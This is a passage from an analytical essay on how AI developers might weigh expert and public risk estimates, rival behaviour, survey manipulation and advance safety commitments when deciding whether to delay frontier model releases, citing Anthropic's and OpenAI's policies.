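The rule can account for the possibility that waiting could let a less careful company take the lead. In the example, waiting removes half the risk from the developer's own model. Suppose there is also a 20% chance that waiting leads a rival to release something twice as dangerous, which it would not otherwise have released. This adds back 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 of the original risk, so *r* falls from 0.5 to 0.1, and the threshold rises from 2% to 10%. If the chance is 30%, *r* is −0.1 and waiting makes a catastrophe more likely, so a higher estimate from the experts would be a stronger reason to go ahead.

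Anthropic relies on this argument in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risk. The company warns that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least protected developers would set the pace and the careful ones could no longer do useful safety research. OpenAI may likewise adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI updates safety rules amid AI race*. Each company's caution therefore depends partly on how cautious its competitors are.

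The objection to waiting is sound, but companies can easily overuse it. Only the danger that waiting *causes* counts against waiting. If a rival is going to release an unsafe model in March regardless, the danger from that model is not a reason to avoid waiting. To use the objection honestly, a developer would have to name the rival, say what the rival would do differently because of the delay, and explain why that is worse. Anthropic acknowledged in July that the situation it feared had not yet arisen.

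The length of the delay matters too. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a pause that everyone honours. In its model, a rival would need 12 months to catch up when the pause starts, but less than six months after two years. Fear of a rival is therefore a better argument against a two-year pause than against a six-week one.

Open statements can weaken the objection by making rivals more likely to wait too. Anthropic's rules include two promises to delay that depend on its competitors. Both apply once Anthropic has, or is about to have, a model that can automate or dramatically speed up AI research. It will delay as needed to contain catastrophic risk if it clearly has a significant lead. It will also delay to match its competitors' safety if there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that the risk is contained. Neither promise covers a close race with at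 least one careless competitor, which is the most likely case. However, the rules also say Anthropic would strongly consider pausing in other cases, and in November it delayed a training run despite a close race.

### Would deference have blocked good inventions?

Many people in history seem to have been right to ignore everyone else. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an essay on LessWrong, lists Ignaz Semmelweis, Harriet Tubman and others, and argues that a general principle of conformity would slow progress further. Bostrom and colleagues admitted in 2013 that their principle of conformity seems to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Church, and called this embarrassing. The principle also seems to imply that Daniel Ellsberg should not have leaked the Pentagon Papers, since most of the people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't.

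"The Unilateralist's Curse" gives several replies to the objection that mavericks have often been right. People may remember the mavericks who succeeded and forget those who failed, such as Thomas Austin, who released rabbits in Australia in 1859 because he thought a few could do little harm. Humanity may also have made what amounts to one long bet on innovation and been lucky that it paid off. Or people in the past may have been so deferential that the curse brought them closer to the right amount of independence. If people are still that deferential, removing the curse alone would make things worse.

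It probably doesn't hold at AI companies, which make money by going ahead. In the experiments by Lewis and colleagues, people who could impose a risky event on a group also mostly held back too little.

By this rule, the essay is right about most inventions, because their worst outcome is not much worse than the cost of waiting. Galileo's telescope, for example, could not have caused human extinction if he had been wrong. If *L* is only twice *B*, and waiting removes half the risk, the threshold is 1/(0.5 × 2), or 100%, so the inventor should never wait. But if the worst outcome is human extinction, *L* is so large that the threshold may be a fraction of a percent.

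Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, reaches a similar conclusion by looking at institutions. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on, even if rivals might have rejected it, because later trials exist to catch the problem. Markets likewise need entrepreneurs who pursue ideas that most people think worthless. Armstrong thinks the curse matters for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, where society has no such protection. In the 1920s governments weren't set up to catch pollution, so the designer of leaded petrol should have been much more careful. Armstrong put future AI in all three categories. Regulation has grown since 2016, but frontier models still don't need approval from a US agency the way drugs do.

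The LessWrong essay makes an exception for fields such as weapons technology, where it says people already understand the potential harms well. People don't understand the potential harms of AI well, since published estimates of the chance of extinction run from roughly zero to 99%.

A developer can defer to others in what it does while keeping its own opinion. One reader of the essay summarized this as "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally". Others still need to know what the developer thinks. *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (2023) notes that copying the people around you can be sensible, because they may know something you don't, but that conformity is sometimes bad for scientific belief. If every researcher moved her estimate towards the last survey before answering the next one, each survey would show more agreement than the last but contain less evidence.

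### Manufactured majorities and convenient surveys

A poll costs little compared with a delayed release, so anyone who wants to stop a model or speed one up can afford to sponsor one. The AI Policy Institute's survey found 82% support for one restriction on advanced AI, but only 21% for a similar one when respondents could choose safety standards instead. An AI company could just as easily ask about curing cancer before mentioning the risks.

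How much damage a slanted poll can do depends on how the developer's policy counts opinion. If a majority has a veto, a slanted poll can stop a good release. If a majority shifts the burden of proof, the developer must persuade a panel, which takes time but leaves the final judgement to people who have seen the evidence. If opinion counts only as evidence about danger, slanting a poll achieves almost nothing. This is another reason to let a majority shift the burden of proof rather than veto a release.

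Developers can also choose the experts whose estimates suit them. The medians described earlier include 0.38% from superforecasters, 3% from AI specialists, 5% from AI researchers and 25% from safety leaders. These describe different events, but a company looking for an excuse may ignore that. If its threshold for holding back were 2%, it could justify going ahead by citing the superforecasters, even though the other three medians are above the threshold.

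The obvious remedy is to set the rules before anyone knows the results. A developer would publish which surveys or panels it will use, how much weight each will get, and how large a majority would shift the burden of proof. If it later overrode the outcome, it would publish its reasons.

Suppose a company promises to take on the burden of proof if at least 60% of adults want AI companies to stop or slow down. In September, Quinnipiac's 77% would have triggered the promise, but the CBS poll's 55% would not have. The company therefore has to specify the exact question as well as the percentage, and ideally a critic of the company should help write the promise.

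Surveys can also go out of date. A company that tied its decisions to the AI Impacts survey would have been using answers from October 2023 well into 2026.

People may answer differently once they know that a release depends on their answers. A specialist who thinks the risk is 5% but badly wants a delay might answer 90%. Using the median protects a developer from a few strategic answers, but not if half the panel answers strategically.

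### Do companies keep promises made in advance?

The best test so far comes from Anthropic. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that the first version of the policy, in 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. Anthropic replaced that commitment in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes a board member who preferred flexible responses to "tying [ourselves] to the mast". An executive said unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

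If a company can drop a promise when competition makes it hard to keep, the promise fails when it is most needed. A promise to respect certain surveys would face the same pressure, and probably more, because a company would find it easier to fault a survey than its own safety rules.

Some flexibility is reasonable, though. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules, most of which dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical. Anthropic had revised its policy eight times by July 2026, and not every change weakened it. An April revision gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its mission, the power to approve the outside reviewers of Anthropic's risk reports.

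Anthropic can change its rules at short notice. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose a change, the board approves it after consulting the trust, and the company does not have to publish it until the day it takes effect. Under a stronger promise, the company could tighten its rules at any time but apply looser ones only to models it had not yet begun to train.

A developer may find it easier to keep publishing its reasons for overriding surveys and expert panels than to keep a promise to obey them. Anthropic already publishes risk reports that explain whether it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks. It asks outside reviewers to comment publicly within 30 days, including on any key claim they dispute. The company could add a page to these reports on each survey or panel it had overridden.

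In the example, the company would have to explain on that page why it used 1.5% when the panel's median was 5%. If its reason was that the panel had misunderstood a fact about the model, a reviewer could ask the panel whether correcting the mistake would change its estimate. After several releases, readers could also see whether the company had ever overridden an outside estimate for being too low.
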